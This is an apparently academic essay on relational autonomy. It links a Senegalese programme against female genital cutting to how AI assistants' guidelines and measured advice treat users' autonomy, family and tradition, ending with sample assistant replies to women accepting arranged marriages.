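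According to Ball's summary in *Prevalence of Female Genital Cutting Declines in Senegalese Villages Following Educational Program*, about thirty women and up to ten men in each village attended three two-hour classes a week for six months and passed on what they learned to a friend or relative. Interviewers questioned women in both groups of villages in December 2000 and January 2003, and also questioned women in the programme villages in January 2002. In June 2002, about 300 villages made a joint declaration at Karcia.

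| Percentage, December 2000 to January 2003 | Women who took the classes | Other women in the same villages | Women in comparison villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of cutting | 72 to 16 | 72 to 28 | 89 to 60 |
| Would have a daughter cut in future | 71 to 12 | 71 to 23 | 89 to 54 |
| Daughters aged 5 to 10 not cut | 21 to 49 | 21 to 44 | 20 to 21 |

(The first survey took all the women in the programme villages together, so their starting figures are the same.)

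Opinion on cutting changed a great deal, even among women who had not attended the classes. It also changed in the comparison villages. Tostan's radio programmes probably reached them, and Senegal had banned cutting in 1999.

The even more impressive figures for daughters are too good to take at face value. The girls who were 5 to 10 in January 2003 had been about 3 to 8 when the study began. At that point, mothers in the programme villages said that 68 percent of girls under five and 21 percent of those aged 5 to 10 were uncut. Because cutting cannot be undone, the share of uncut girls aged 5 to 10 two years later should have been under 40 percent even if every family had stopped that day, but the women who took the classes reported 49 percent.

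Chance could explain part of the gap, since the samples were small. The interviewers also didn't always talk to the same women, because a drought had sent many people to the cities. And some mothers may have hidden what they had done. An eighteen-year-old participant told the researchers that people had been frightened since a whole family near Dabo went to prison.

The girls under five are a better guide, since more of them were still uncut when the classes began. In the programme villages, the uncut share of this group rose from 68 percent to 78 percent among participants' daughters and 83 percent among other women's daughters. In the comparison villages it rose from 77 percent to 81 percent. So the programme probably did reduce cutting, but by less than the headline figure. Among girls under two, about one in eight in the programme villages had been cut by the end, compared with none of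 the 26 in the comparison villages. Diop and colleagues infer that families who still wanted to cut were doing it earlier.

The study also does not show how much the Karcia declaration contributed. Participants' approval of cutting had already fallen to 21 percent by January 2002, five months before the declaration. Only about a quarter of the women who had taken the classes and heard of the declaration attended it, and many other villagers doubted that people would keep to it.

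### When marriage is not the reason

If cutting is a marriage convention, then within any group that intermarries, nearly everyone should do it or nearly nobody should. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and at no other time in her early childhood, so the researchers used photographs of the feet of girls starting school instead of relying on parents' reports. Doctors also asked the girls about cutting during their medical examinations.

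Cutting rates ranged from low to high with no gap between the two, and only one community reached 100 percent. Families that cut lived next door to families that didn't. In every community, some people said they would refuse a marriage over the issue, so marriage mattered to part of the population but didn't keep everyone to the same practice. The University of Zurich (2015), where the researchers worked, warned that a declaration in such a place might simply bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

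*The socioeconomic dynamics of trends in female genital mutilation/cutting across Africa* reports that the practice has declined faster in countries where it was less common to begin with, which is some evidence that it is a convention. But a custom that educated or urban families drop first might decline in the same way. The findings from Gezira also may not apply to Kolda, where villagers brought up marriage without prompting from theorists.

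Even in Senegal, marriage is only part of the reason for cutting. Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, put more weight on relations among women in Senegal and The Gambia. An uncut woman there may face harassment and exclusion by other women, and being cut shows her elders that she has learned to respect them. Mackie and LeJeune (2009), in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, widened the theory to include social rewards and penalties of this kind. A joint decision can still help here, but the older women would have to make it. Shell-Duncan, Moreau and colleagues (2018), in *The role of older women in contesting norms*, regard these women as possible leaders of change.

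A pledge does not help a mother who believes that God wants her daughter cut, because she would still have her reason even if all her neighbours stopped. During the Kolda study, the share of men who thought Islam recommended cutting rose in both groups of villages, probably because an important religious leader had spoken against the ban. Such a mother needs to talk with an imam like Malicounda's and then think the matter through for herself.

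### Meyers on skills

Diana Meyers argued in 2000 that women can act autonomously in complying with genital cutting as well as in refusing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that some women conclude that tradition, marriage or having children matters more to them than bodily integrity. She thinks that because people disagree so much about how to rank these goods, nobody is in a position to say that such women never choose autonomously.

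Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills, so she favours education that exercises introspection, empathy and imagination. A teacher might ask a class to picture women who share their religion but don't practise cutting. The students can then consider the custom separately from their faith, without having to doubt that faith. The women of Malicounda already had an example in their Wolof neighbours, who were respected Muslims and didn't cut.

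Imagination matters here because when everyone has had the same operation, women cannot learn through introspection that its effects are unusual. In Mackie's account, infibulated women in Sudan told an interviewer that their urination was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes.

Meyers's and Mackie's accounts complement each other. A class can help a woman see that she would rather stop, and an agreement among families lets her act on that preference. But Meyers's claim about autonomous compliance is most convincing for an adult deciding about her own body, and a mother in Kolda is usually deciding about a toddler's. Even if she decides with great insight, the decision is hers and not the girl's. Green made a similar point about parents who take a child out of school.

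### Whose aim it was

Mackie says that Tostan's programme didn't directly aim to end cutting, and that nobody told participants what to do. Melching told him that arriving with an agenda often backfires, because villagers take it to mean that the visitors don't accept them as they are.

This is hard to reconcile with some of what happened. In Malicounda the facilitator raised the subject and continued to raise it for days after the women had refused. In Kolda a German aid project for the elimination of genital cutting provided the money, and the researchers measured success by counting uncut girls. Diop and colleagues ask "Who resisted change?" about the women who still strongly approved of cutting, half of whom had taken the classes. On Meyers's view, some of these women may have been the programme's successes. To find out, an evaluator would have had to ask how they reached their opinion.

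People in at least one village thought the programme had an agenda and objected to it. The village head disliked the theme of cutting and wanted the class closed, and the son of the women's group president demanded that the villagers tear down the hut and expel the facilitator. According to one informant, people thought the programme had come to fight their traditional culture and Islam. They were partly right about the culture, though the programme did not oppose Islam.

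The objection is correct. Tostan taught respectfully, but somebody else's goal helped determine what it taught and what counted as a good result. The programme still wasn't a fraud, since the health information was true and villages could say no. Thirteen of the ninety villages that took the classes did not join the Karcia declaration, and 223 joined without having taken any.

A good reason to end genital cutting is that it injures small children who can't consent, which has little to do with their mothers' autonomy. A teacher can believe this, as Khader's list of basic needs would allow, without thinking that the mothers are dupes. Saying so openly would be more respectful than waiting for the class to reach the conclusion the funders had in mind. This defence is stronger for some practices than for others. Earp and Johnsdotter (2021) complain that policy often ignores how much genital cutting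 varies between societies. The mildest form, a pinprick, may leave no lasting damage, so someone who wanted to end it would need a different argument.

Outsiders who want to respect tradition can also bring their own aims. Some reformers propose keeping the initiation ceremony and dropping only the cutting. The delegates at Diabougou unanimously rejected this. One of them said that they had been cutting babies without any ceremony, and that the idea was "a romantic notion you westerners have".

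A joint decision also binds people who didn't want it. After Malicounda's declaration, villagers said they would identify and punish anyone who broke it. A mother there who still believes in cutting now can't safely act on her view, just as a mother who doubted the practice once couldn't. Her daughter's interests are a good reason to accept that, but the mother has fewer options than before.

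## What AI assistants are told about autonomy and what they advise

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for the GPT models behind ChatGPT. These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave. Both companies use them in training and admit that their models don't always follow them. People who ask an assistant about a marriage or a sick parent can look up how it is meant to behave, whereas the women who took Tostan's classes in Senegal had to work out the programme's aims for themselves.

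It is hard to write rules for giving advice without assuming something about what autonomy is, even in documents like these two, which aren't works of philosophy. Each company makes different assumptions in different passages.

### A user's own life and purview

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude should pay attention to when someone asks for help, including what the person wants right now, their deeper goals, their autonomy and their wellbeing. Under autonomy, it tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide things within their "own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

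A user has this right however well she reflects, and whether or not her values would pass Christman's test or Stoljar's. The right resembles the minimal standard that Narayan proposed for the state. It would let Claude mention a worry about a woman's arranged marriage and then help her accept the match.

People disagree about which decisions fall within a person's "purview". A programmer's code is usually her own business, but parents who arrange a marriage think the decision is partly theirs. Fan's supporters would say that a patient's treatment falls within the family's purview. Anthropic sides against them by giving the right to decide to the individual user, much as a doctor does by asking the patient who should decide. The word is also unclear when parents make decisions about their children's lives. Most people would say that a mother who asks for help choosing her son's school is acting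 within her purview, but hardly anyone outside communities that practice genital cutting would say the same of a mother who wants it for her daughter.

Askell and colleagues use a different standard, accepting reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then her reliance is fine. It may not be acceptable if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

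Like other procedural tests, this one has trouble with the Deferential Wife. Suppose she begins asking Claude which clothes to buy and which guests to invite, as she used to ask her husband. She would probably endorse this for much the same reasons she endorsed deferring to him. But Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to take account of when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest. Claude could make that judgement about her welfare without deciding whether she is autonomous. Khader would probably prefer this approach, though it requires Claude to have a view about what is good for her.

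Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to impose its own idea of a good life, so they suggest that it draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another. People tend to regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. People also tend to see honesty and encouraging "genuine connection" as signs of care.

The strength of this list is that people in most traditions would accept every item on it. But people who agree on the list can disagree about how it applies to a particular case. When Hajja Asma told women at a Cairo mosque to be patient with a harsh husband, she was passing on what people in her tradition had learned about marriage. A critic would say she was enabling an unhealthy pattern, which is also on the list of corrosive things.

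The constitution is most clearly relational about emotional support. If someone relies on Claude for this, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having "other beneficial sources of support". This assumes that relationships are good for people, which fits a causally relational account of autonomy and doesn't require a constitutive one.

A lonely woman might tell Claude that she talks to it every night because her sisters only ever tell her to obey her husband. Before encouraging her to spend more time with them, Claude would need some idea of whether they are good for her, and it would have heard only her side. Anthropic's rule reduces the conflict between supporting her autonomy and supporting her family ties, but the conflict returns when Claude has to judge which ties are "beneficial."

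Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, can also change how it gives advice by giving it a persona and restricting what it discusses. A church could use this to offer an adviser that speaks from within its tradition, and many members might prefer that to a general-purpose assistant. But Askell and colleagues note that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. A woman using such an app may therefore not know whose views she is hearing, as she would if she visited her minister.

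They think Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. On a matrimonial website, a woman with doubts about a match could then get no help with them. In a similar example about an airline, they suggest Claude tell the customer it can't discuss the subject. The same answer would at least let the woman know to ask somewhere else.

### Human agency and social norms in the Model Spec

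OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is almost exactly what promoting autonomy means. It describes care as including following the relevant social and professional norms, which in some families would amount to respecting tradition. OpenAI therefore wants its models to both promote autonomy and respect tradition, although an adviser seems to have to choose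 between them.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets modest rules on agency. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that if a user wants to learn a skill but asks GPT to do the work for her, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It should encourage her ties with other people where this fits her goals, and avoid replacing them.

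The condition about the user's goals makes this different from Anthropic's rule. GPT encourages the relationships that fit those goals, so it doesn't have to decide which ones are beneficial. This is more respectful, but it does less for the Deferential Wife, whose goals may not include keeping up her own friendships when she moves to the new city. Claude might still ask about her friends because it is supposed to care about her having other support.

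*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's guidance on what GPT should do when a user may regret what she is asking for. GPT should consider how she might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so GPT can mention that. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces her judgement with its own. GPT mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

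OpenAI lets GPT treat a user's likely second thoughts as a reason to mention something, but not to overrule her. This is a sensible way to use the idea of endorsement on reflection. The woman who asked for help accepting a marriage would still get that help, even if GPT expected her to change her mind.

The weak point is deciding when to mention a possible regret. GPT can't raise them all, so it has to predict which people are likely to have second thoughts. If it predicts that women will regret arranged marriages more often than love matches, it will question brides entering arranged marriages and congratulate those marrying for love. Each conversation might follow the rule, but the overall effect would be to favour love matches.

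OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore her earlier request, while refusing would give that request too much weight. GPT should ask whether she means this as an exception or would rather wait before deciding.

The example works because both wishes belong to the same person, who is there to choose between them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This one gives little guidance on the woman whose parents have chosen her husband, because she never asked GPT to hold her to anything, and if a doubt comes up, it may have come from GPT rather than from her.

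Under a new rule about social norms, GPT should follow the norms of the situation it is working in, because its work also affects people other than the user. If several approaches would be acceptable and it has reason to think the user wants to compare them, it should briefly explain the important trade-offs.

Families have norms about how to disagree as well as what to decide. Suppose a woman wants to tell her parents she needs more time, and daughters in her community raise such things through an aunt. GPT could help her write to the aunt, which would follow the norm and also help her get what she wants. But if the norm is that daughters don't ask for more time at all, GPT can't both follow it and strengthen her ability to choose. 日本時事新聞 says that OpenAI offers the five values as a way to handle tensions between personal and social interests and between immediate instructions and long-term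 goals, both of which this family has.

Users can often decide whether an assistant promotes autonomy or respects tradition. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Some change only on explicit instruction, and the weakest change when the context makes the user's wishes clear. A woman who says she wants to discuss the match as a believer, without debating whether parents should choose, has given GPT a good reason not to raise that question.

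Like Blackhall's advice that doctors ask first, this approach lets the user choose deference. It works less well for someone who doesn't know she can change the defaults, or would never think to tell an adviser how to advise her.

### Ten dilemmas from ten countries

The companies' rules depend heavily on what the models assume about people. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to measure these assumptions by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in early 2026, before OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec. In the one about arranged marriage, the user's family strongly favours a match with someone educated and financially secure. The user feels no emotional connection, but the family says feelings grow after commitment and has begun making plans. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

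The study covered ten countries. Some prompts were in English and others in a local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated all 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with figures from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

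On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of Japan.

These gaps are much less informative than they look. For arranged marriage, the comparison is with a survey question that Jeripity Venkata describes as being about divorce. That is a poor match, since someone may think that parents should choose a spouse and also that a miserable couple should be able to part. The figures also don't look like attitudes to divorce, because Indians come out as slightly more accepting of it than Americans, and Nigeria scores exactly 1 and Japan exactly 5. Jeripity Venkata explains such values as the ends of the answer scale, but a national average could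 reach either end only if everybody gave the same extreme answer.

The study seems to have used the wrong survey questions, and so compared advice about marriage with opinions on other subjects. In the survey's questionnaire for that wave, question 45, which the study treats as a question about divorce, asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 75, which the study uses for attitudes to married women's careers, asks about confidence in universities.

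The ratings of the advice don't have this problem, and a reader can estimate the averages by adding the gaps to the survey figures.

| Dilemma | Gap from the survey figure | Approximate rating of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new wife should give up her career | +1.85 | 4.3 |
| Whether to accept an arranged marriage | +1.78 | 4.2 |
| Whether to leave an unhappy marriage | +1.44 | 3.9 |
| Whether to miss a religious event for work | −0.04 | 3.2 |
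| Whether to challenge a manager | −0.26 | 3.1 |

The models gave fairly individualist advice about marriage and nearly balanced advice about managers. The same calculation gives an average of about 3.0 for India, which is the middle of the scale, and 3.9 for Nigeria. English counted as Nigeria's local language, so one of the three versions of each Nigerian prompt didn't indicate that the user was Nigerian. This may have raised Nigeria's average.

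A high rating doesn't show that the models introduced a value the user lacked. The new wife says she doesn't want to give up her career. In other dilemmas, a student hates the degree their parents chose, and someone whose family forbids therapy feels they need help. An adviser who supports what these people already want will sound individualist. An adviser who respects tradition would also listen to the doubts in the arranged marriage case, because the user raised them.

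None of the ten prompts comes from someone who wants to do what her family asks and needs help doing it. The study therefore can't show whether the models would try to talk such a user out of it, which is the main worry about an adviser set on promoting autonomy. This would be easy to test by keeping the arranged marriage prompt and changing only what the user wants.

Another weakness is that only AI judges rated the answers. Their instructions included the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, so they couldn't check what the user had asked for. The correlation between their main ratings was 0.575, which is only moderate agreement. Jeripity Venkata warns that the judges may share the biases of the models they were rating, and recommends having native speakers from each culture check them.

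### Scoring autonomy and family duty

The judges also scored each answer for autonomy and for family orientation. Llama's scores hardly varied, so Jeripity Venkata used only DeepSeek's. Average autonomy scores ranged from 4.37 for Gemini to 4.64 for GPT-5.4, while the average family orientation score across the three models was 2.77. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push users towards personal autonomy and away from family duty.

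The autonomy figure is plausible, though a model might get a high score just by reminding people that the decision is theirs. The family figure is nearly impossible to interpret. The judges' instructions gave one scale for every score, from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. A score of 2.77 means that the advice leaned slightly towards the family if DeepSeek followed that scale, but the opposite if it gave higher scores to answers that showed more concern for the family.

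Scoring autonomy and family duty separately is the better method, provided that the scales are clear, even though on relational accounts the two are not opposed. An adviser might tell the woman to explain her doubts to her mother and ask for another month before anyone books a hall. That advice could score high on both autonomy and concern for the family. If close ties usually support self-direction, a good deal of advice should score high on both, and a researcher could check whether it does.

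A single scale from collectivist to individualist cannot show an answer moving towards both ends at once. The study's main measure is therefore based on an opposition that relational theorists reject. Someone with a constitutive account, on which autonomy partly consists in being recognised by other people, could object even to separate scales, because advice that helps a daughter win her mother's respect would also be advice about her autonomy. But a researcher would still have to look at both the daughter's autonomy and her relationship with her mother to find out whether the advice has that effect.

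The models also seemed to change their advice when users named their country, always in the collectivist direction, but the comparison was with only ten American answers from each model. Language seemed to make less difference. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. These effects are small, and machine translation could account for some of them.

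Advice should sometimes depend on where a person lives, because divorce law and the consequences of leaving home vary from place to place. But when a model gives an Indian user more family-centred advice because of her nationality, the advice rests on a guess about what she values. The Los Angeles survey of elderly patients showed how often such guesses would be wrong, and Appiah would add that they prescribe how someone of her nationality should live.

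### Advice to people with less power

*Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) draws more on the philosophers and cites the paper in which Mackenzie discussed Mrs H. In this approach, autonomy involves self-trust and authority over one's own decisions as well as having options. Ghanbari Haez wrote scenarios for users in roles such as student, patient and employee. Each scenario includes a constraint, such as time pressure or a workplace hierarchy, and a short statement of what the user wants, such as "I want to decide myself but I need help thinking".

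Ghanbari Haez classifies the models' advice as conformity, assertion or compromise, and also scores whether it leaves the decision to the user, offers real alternatives and treats the user as competent. The models strongly favored compromise. They put more pressure on people in weaker roles to negotiate and defer, and gave people in stronger roles more support for asserting themselves. Ghanbari Haez's summary of the research doesn't name the models or give figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

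Mackenzie would have reason to worry about this pattern. If others already act as if a junior employee's opinion doesn't count, an adviser who tells her to give way may reinforce that view. This would be the same kind of damage that Mrs H's husband did to her, though he did it more brutally.

But caution can also be good advice. Khader's Lydia might lose her career by acting as though her colleagues saw her as an equal, and a student who challenges a professor usually has more to lose than the professor does. An adviser who encouraged the student and the professor equally to speak up would ignore that difference. An adviser might tell an employee that her manager probably knows best, or that she may well be right but could lose her job. Both answers might count as pressure to defer, but only the second treats her as a competent judge of the problem. Ghanbari Haez could distinguish them by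 reporting the competence score alongside the stance.

The three stances suit some users better than others. Ghanbari Haez describes relational dilemmas as conflicts between self-interest and obligations. This fits an employee who wants a holiday when her team needs her, but not a father who refuses treatment partly to spare his daughter, since her welfare is one of his own deepest concerns. If a model supports his refusal, it is unclear whether a researcher should call that conformity with a duty or assertion of what he wants, and "compromise" would describe it poorly.

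The test is also easier because it starts from a user who wants to decide for herself, so a model that leaves the decision to her is doing what she asked. A Korean American patient who wants her son to decide would be a harder case, because a model that kept returning the decision to her would score well for autonomy while ignoring her request. The other scores could mislead in a similar way. Amal was trying to become shyer, and a model that offered her five alternatives to shyness might have scored better but helped her less.

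### Choosing between two roles

*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how models choose between conflicting roles. It contains 13,914 short stories, written by a language model, in which a narrator faces the demands of two roles and can't meet both. One illustration is a researcher with a paper deadline whose child develops a high fever. The stories use 65 roles from family life, work, religion, friendship and other relationships, and wider society, and vary how urgent each demand is. Shin, Song and colleagues asked ten models "Which role should I prioritize in this situation?" and allowed only one choice.

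Shin and colleagues used urgency as the standard because people agree more about urgency than about which roles matter. When three human annotators checked 300 examples, their majority verdict matched the urgency labels 98 percent of the time. On the main measure, a model that always followed urgency would score 0, and one that followed a fixed ranking of roles would score 125. The ten models scored between 72 and 86.

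Shin and colleagues are probably too harsh in saying that the models did worse than chance, which they put at a score of 50. For each pair of roles, only three stories make a given role the more urgent one, and three random choices can't split evenly. If each model answered each story once, random choice would score about 75 on average, which is still a bad score but about the same as the models'.

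The models seemed to rely on preferences for particular roles. Shin and colleagues report that, overall, the models favoured family and occupational roles. GPT-4.1 favoured occupations by a wide margin, and its preferences changed when the researchers described the user. The scores below show the average strength of GPT-4.1's preference for roles in each of the five areas, and they add up to 100.

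| How the researchers described the user to GPT-4.1 | Family | Occupation | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 16.3 | 70.3 | 4.7 |
| Man | 26.7 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| Woman | 18.6 | 64.0 | 6.6 |
| White | 17.5 | 69.0 | 5.1 |
| Black | 17.8 | 68.5 | 5.2 |
| Asian | 23.6 | 62.9 | 5.8 |
| Hispanic | 22.9 | 63.1 | 5.9 |

The low figures for religion mean that GPT-4.1 would usually favour a user's job over her duties to her congregation when the two clashed. It also gave more weight to family when the user was Asian or Hispanic, apparently guessing from group membership, as seems to have happened with Jeripity Venkata's country labels. It recommended family roles more strongly to men than to women, despite the usual focus on women's duties at home.

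These figures don't measure support for autonomy, because helping a father leave work to look after his child may be what he wants or what everyone expects of him. The stories describe what other people expect of the narrator and leave the decision open, and the models had to answer without asking questions. A good adviser would want to know which role mattered more to the father, or whether someone else could take the child to hospital. Shin and colleagues point out that an available partner could change the right answer.

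A forced-choice question treats its options as opposed more completely than any rating scale does. That is reasonable in a test of role conflicts, which is designed so that the narrator can't do both. Many family disagreements, though, only appear to require such a choice until people discuss them. A woman who thinks she must choose between her job and her marriage may find that her future husband never wanted her to stop working and only his mother did. A model that answered "wife" or "accountant" would have kept her from learning this.

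We can still learn something from the test about a model's defaults, which matter most when people ask short questions and act on the answers. The user with the lava cake had at least told GPT something about herself, but somebody who types one sentence about a dying grandmother and a job interview will get advice that mostly reflects the model's own priorities.

### Whether the judgement is the user's own

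In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. They did not set autonomy against family. Severe forms of this risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or how to live.

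A woman having trouble with her husband might ask Claude whether he is manipulating her. If Claude tells her to put protecting herself ahead of talking to him, it may replace a priority that was really hers. The same would be true if it told a woman who wanted to protect herself that family comes first. Her autonomy depends on how she reached her judgement, not on whether she sides with her relatives. A woman who thinks through a proposed marriage with Claude and then does as her parents wish isn't necessarily less autonomous than one who refuses.

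This comes close to what Christman wanted from a theory of autonomy, and it has a similar limitation. The study is designed to detect influence from Claude, so it mostly misses values the user already held. The Deferential Wife could ask for help writing a cheerful letter about moving to her husband's new city, and nothing in the conversation would look wrong. A researcher would also have trouble telling whether she had changed her mind or lost her own view, because a transcript seldom shows what she valued before the conversation.

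Users gave higher ratings to conversations that carried more of this risk. People apparently like having someone settle a hard question for them, at least at the time. This is a problem for a company that learns from users' ratings. It also shows why Anthropic's standard, reliance that people would endorse on reflection, has to require more than user satisfaction.

One pattern Sharma and colleagues found was firm moral verdicts on people who weren't part of the conversation. A clinician who suspects that a son is bullying his mother can talk to her alone and then to him, but Claude usually hears from only one of the people involved. If it tells a woman that her mother is controlling, it has judged the relationship to be oppressive rather than supportive, and she may carry that judgment back into the relationship.

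## One request for advice answered under each account

Three women send an AI assistant the same message: "My parents have arranged a marriage for me. Please help me accept it, and help me write them a letter saying yes." All three are adults, and nobody has threatened any of them with violence.

If Rina refused, her parents would be disappointed for a few weeks and then suggest somebody else. Salma has no income, and her parents have told her that if she refuses she must move out and they will stop speaking to her. The only reason Devi gives for accepting is that her parents decide, and she has never mentioned what would happen if she refused.

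The assistant can't tell from the message which of the three wrote it, so its first reply needs to suit all of them. After that, it can rely only on what she adds.

### Verdicts and advice

On Narayan's minimal account, any uncoerced adult of sound mind chooses autonomously. The procedural account covers tests of reflection such as Friedman's and Christman's. The answerability account is Westlund's, and the content-based account is Stoljar's early one about oppressive norms. External-power accounts, such as Oshana's, concern how much control a woman actually has. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett defends another account of this kind, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it hard to subject her to their wills. Mackenzie's three dimensions combine several of these concerns.

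The table assumes that the assistant is trying to promote autonomy as each account defines it. Most of the philosophers don't say what an adviser should do, so the last column is an extrapolation from their views.

| Account | Rina | Salma | Devi | What the assistant must find out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless her parents' ultimatum counts as coercion | Autonomous | Whether anyone is forcing her | Help as she asked |
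| Procedural | Autonomous if the match fits what she cares about | The same, but pressure makes it harder to tell | Depends how she would feel about her deference if she reflected on it | What matters most to her and how she came to accept | Give her a chance to reflect, then help |
| Answerability | Autonomous if she is ready to answer for her choice | The same, and "I would lose my family" is an answer of her own | Doubtful if she would refer every question to her parents | Whether she treats questions as hers to answer | Ask for her reasons without insisting |
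| Content-based | Not autonomous if she accepts because she thinks single women are worthless | Autonomous if she rejects such norms and only fears the penalty | Not autonomous if she can't question an oppressive norm of obedience | Which norms she believes | Help, but question the oppressive norms |
| External power | Autonomous in this decision | Not autonomous | Unclear | What would happen if she refused | Help her find money, allies or somewhere to go |
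| Mackenzie: self-determination | Strong | Weak | Unclear | Her freedom and opportunities | Look for more options |
| Mackenzie: self-governance | Strong if accepting fits her values | The same | Doubtful | Her values and her skill in living by them | Help her work out what she wants |
| Mackenzie: self-authorization | Probably strong | Her parents deny her a say, whatever she thinks of herself | Weak if she thinks her opinion doesn't count | Whether she and her family think she is entitled to a say | Treat her opinion as worth hearing |

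An assistant that relied on only one of these accounts could easily worry about the wrong woman. Suppose Salma thinks the custom is nonsense but goes along with it to avoid losing her home, while Rina, whose parents would forgive her for refusing, believes that an unmarried woman her age has failed. On a content-based account, Salma is autonomous and Rina isn't, while the reverse is true on an external-power account.

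Even Rina's power to refuse may be smaller than it looks. Stoljar discusses Joseph Raz's view that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, so a woman who can only become a nun or a wife isn't autonomous. Rina can turn down this man, but if her parents will keep suggesting others until she accepts one, she may not be able to stay single. The assistant would have to ask her about marriage in general to find this out, and she only mentioned one match.

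Garnett argues that self-worth and a capacity for critical reflection matter to autonomy because they make a person harder to dominate. On his view, if Devi lacks them, she could have a good salary and her own flat and still have little autonomy, because her parents could control her just by telling her what they want.

All the accounts allow the assistant to help with the letter. Even if Salma isn't autonomous, refusing to help would give her no more control over her life, and she could write the letter without help. The accounts also all allow a role for people within her tradition. An aunt who had doubts before her own wedding might get Devi to say what she thinks, and might persuade Salma's parents to wait. A religious teacher who insists on the bride's consent could question a norm of obedience with more authority than an assistant has.

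If she hasn't raised a doubt, the accounts differ on what the assistant should ask. On the minimal account, it has no reason to ask why she is accepting. On the answerability account, that is the main question. On an external-power account, asking her reasons matters much less than asking what would happen if she said no. An assistant that respected her tradition would ask neither question unless something she wrote suggested that she was in danger.

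### Three replies

An assistant could answer the original message like this:

> I can help with both. What would you most like your parents to hear from you? A sentence or two in your own words is enough, and I'll build the letter around it. To get used to the idea, you could ask a married cousin or an aunt how she managed it, and spend some time with him if your families allow it. If any part of this still feels undecided, we can talk about that too.

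The last sentence is a compromise that lets her raise a doubt without asking her for one, and Rina can ignore it. Jeripity Venkata lists "follow your heart" among typical phrases in the models' advice on marriage. That phrase might have suited the reluctant user in that study, but none of these women has said that she wants something else.

Suppose Salma writes back that if she said no she couldn't go on living at home. The assistant now knows something about her power to refuse:

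> That's a lot to depend on one answer. I'll help with the letter whatever you decide. Is there anyone your parents listen to who could ask them for more time? I can also explain what help with housing and money is available where you live, in case you ever want it. If other people can read your phone, you may want to delete this conversation.

This reply doesn't tell her to refuse. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four AI assistants with a Reddit forum for relationship advice, and finds that the assistants notice harm but are reluctant to give clear permission to act. Some reluctance is reasonable here, since Salma would lose her home and the assistant would lose nothing. But an assistant can give her practical information without telling her what to do. Her parents would probably see the offer about housing as an attack on the family, so an assistant that respected tradition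 might leave it out.

Devi writes only that her parents decide these things:

> Then the letter can say that you trust them with this decision. Is there anything you'd like them to know before they make it?

With this question, the assistant accepts her description of how her family works and still asks what she thinks. If she says she would like to finish her course first, the assistant can put that in the letter. If she says there is nothing, the assistant still can't tell whether she is content or has never learned to have an opinion.

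### What the assistant can't see

The assistant has only one person's words and can't check them. Salma's parents may have spoken in anger and not meant it, and Rina may be wrong to think her parents would forgive her.

Despite these limits, an assistant judging whether a woman is autonomous has good reason to ask her. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, argues that outsiders who call someone non-autonomous without consulting her disrespect her and may well misjudge her. Lee would also set a high burden of proof for denying her autonomy, but warns that a fluent answer can hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing.

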